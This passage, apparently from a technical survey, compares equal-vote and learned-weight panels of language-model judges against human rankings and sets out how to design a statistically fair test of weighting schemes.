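The differences between the three council panels are small. With nine models, two swaps between neighbours in the ranking are enough to move the correlation from 0.88 to 0.92. One judge, DBRX, scored 0.917 by itself. If there were no ties, 0.917 is the only possible correlation that rounds to 0.92, so DBRX matched the full council on this measure. According to the paper's abstract, however, the council agreed with people better than any single judge did.

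DBRX ranked tenth of the twenty models as a candidate, so weights based on candidate scores wouldn't have singled it out. More generally, Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well a model did on this task and several measures of how it judged, such as its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped.

The council's one clear advantage over DBRX was that its confidence intervals separated 90.5% of all pairs of candidates, compared with 50.5%. But the council also had twenty times as many verdicts, which narrows the intervals even if the verdicts share the same biases.

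Equal votes can also work despite some bad judges. When Zhao and colleagues added simulated judges that voted at random, larger councils kept more stable rankings, even when the share of random judges stayed the same. Beyond about nine judges and 50 questions, adding more of either helped little.

The council compared every model with a smaller one from Qwen1.5-110B's own family. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this favoured Qwen1.5-110B, which came first, ahead of GPT-4o, the leader of Chatbot Arena at the time. No choice of weights would have fixed this likely problem.

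Agreement with people can be much lower on single answers than on rankings. Margalit and colleagues compared the average peer marks for 540 answers with marks from one human annotator, who was also one of the researchers, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.577. The correlations in the table are higher partly because averaging hundreds of answers per model removes much of the noise. In addition, about 90% of the human marks were 7 or higher, which left little variation to predict.

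Panels of small judges have had mixed results. The best known is PoLL, from 2024. According to Kohli, it beat single large judges across six data sets but was compared with the average individual judge rather than the best one. A panel can beat its average member by cancelling out individual quirks and still do worse than its best member.

Equal votes did worse in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers. Eight model judges predicted whether people preferred answer A, answer B or neither. Their majority vote was right only 47.9% and 50.4% of the time in the two test conditions, while random guessing would score about 33%. A single small judge, Qwen3-8B, did significantly better in both conditions after training on human preferences. Human labels may therefore be more useful for training one judge than for weighting eight untrained ones.

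### Comparing equal and learned weights directly

Kohli tested equal and learned weights on the same votes from nine judges, with 1,000 items from each data set. One method set each judge's weight to its accuracy on four fifths of the items and tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every item had been in a test. Dawid-Skene used no labels. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

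| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights equal to accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |

The accuracy weights made almost no difference because the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI, their accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. The five least accurate judges have a total weight of 3.30 and the four most accurate have 2.78, so the larger group always wins. The weights could do little more than break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items, and the gain of 0.2 points amounts to two items.

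Kohli attributes the small gains to the judges' shared mistakes, but these weights would have changed almost nothing even if the mistakes had been independent. Logarithmic weights wouldn't have helped much either. On MNLI, they would have given the best four judges almost exactly the same total weight as the worst five.

Dawid-Skene changed more verdicts, with mixed results. It lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI.

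Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a larger effect than reweighting all nine. It raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.6. Gemini's mistakes overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, though it wasn't one of the least accurate judges. The gain is probably an overestimate, because Kohli tried removing each judge in turn and Gemini's removal stood out only after the results were in.

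Other direct comparisons mostly fit the theory. The gains were small in Qian and colleagues' study and for BBQ on HUMAINE. They were larger for PiCO and the exam with human labels, whose panels included very poor judges. Xu and colleagues also found a clear improvement on Chatbot Arena data.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of unequal weights against equal ones uses the same verdicts and the same ranking formula for both, because changing the formula can alter the ranking more than the adjustment being tested. When Margalit and colleagues replaced average marks with sequential Elo ratings, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.755 with the old one. Correcting for how harshly each judge marked changed the ranking less, with correlations of 0.979 and 0.993.

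The test should also include two simpler alternatives, the best single judge and equal votes after removing the weakest judges. Otherwise, a complicated scheme may get credit for a gain that comes from ignoring a few bad judges.

Researchers can't use the same human labels to help set the weights and to measure how well the weights work. The simplest solution is to split the questions into two parts, using one to estimate weights, choose the best judge and decide which judges to remove, and the other only for the final comparison. A scheme that needs no labels can skip the first part, but its designers still shouldn't adjust its settings after seeing the human ranking.

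The result needs an interval on the difference between the two schemes, since separate intervals for each don't show how much they differ on the same data. One way to calculate it is to resample the questions:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all the human and model verdicts on each question together.
2. Estimate the weights again and compute both rankings. If the weights come from a separate set of labelled questions, resample that set too.
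3. Subtract the equal-weight ranking's correlation with the human ranking from the weighted ranking's correlation.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

An interval computed by resampling questions will be too narrow if some of the questions are repeats. The models in Margalit and colleagues' study wrote 420 questions, but a human check found only 346 distinct tasks among them. Researchers should therefore keep near-identical questions together when they resample.

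For single verdicts, only the comparisons on which the two schemes disagree can show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 comparisons. The weighted panel would need to be right on at least 33 of them for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That is a net gain of 16 verdicts, or 1.6 percentage points, so a test of this size would usually miss a smaller improvement.

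The candidates should include many of similar strength. If every candidate is far ahead of the next, both schemes will find the right order, as they did with Peer Rank's original five models. But close candidates require more human votes. If people prefer the better of two models 55% of the time, a 95% interval typically needs about 400 independent votes to rule out a tie. With too few votes, the test may penalise a scheme for disagreeing with a human ranking that is partly due to chance.

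A test should also cover several panels, chosen before anyone sees the results. Some should contain judges of similar quality and others a mix of strong and weak ones, because theory predicts very different gains for the two kinds of panel.

Finally, the reference ranking must not come from the method under test, a problem in Xu and colleagues' test of small panels. Human votes or known answers avoid this problem. To remove any careless human voters, researchers can set a rule in advance, such as a minimum score on a few obvious comparisons, and then count the remaining votes equally.
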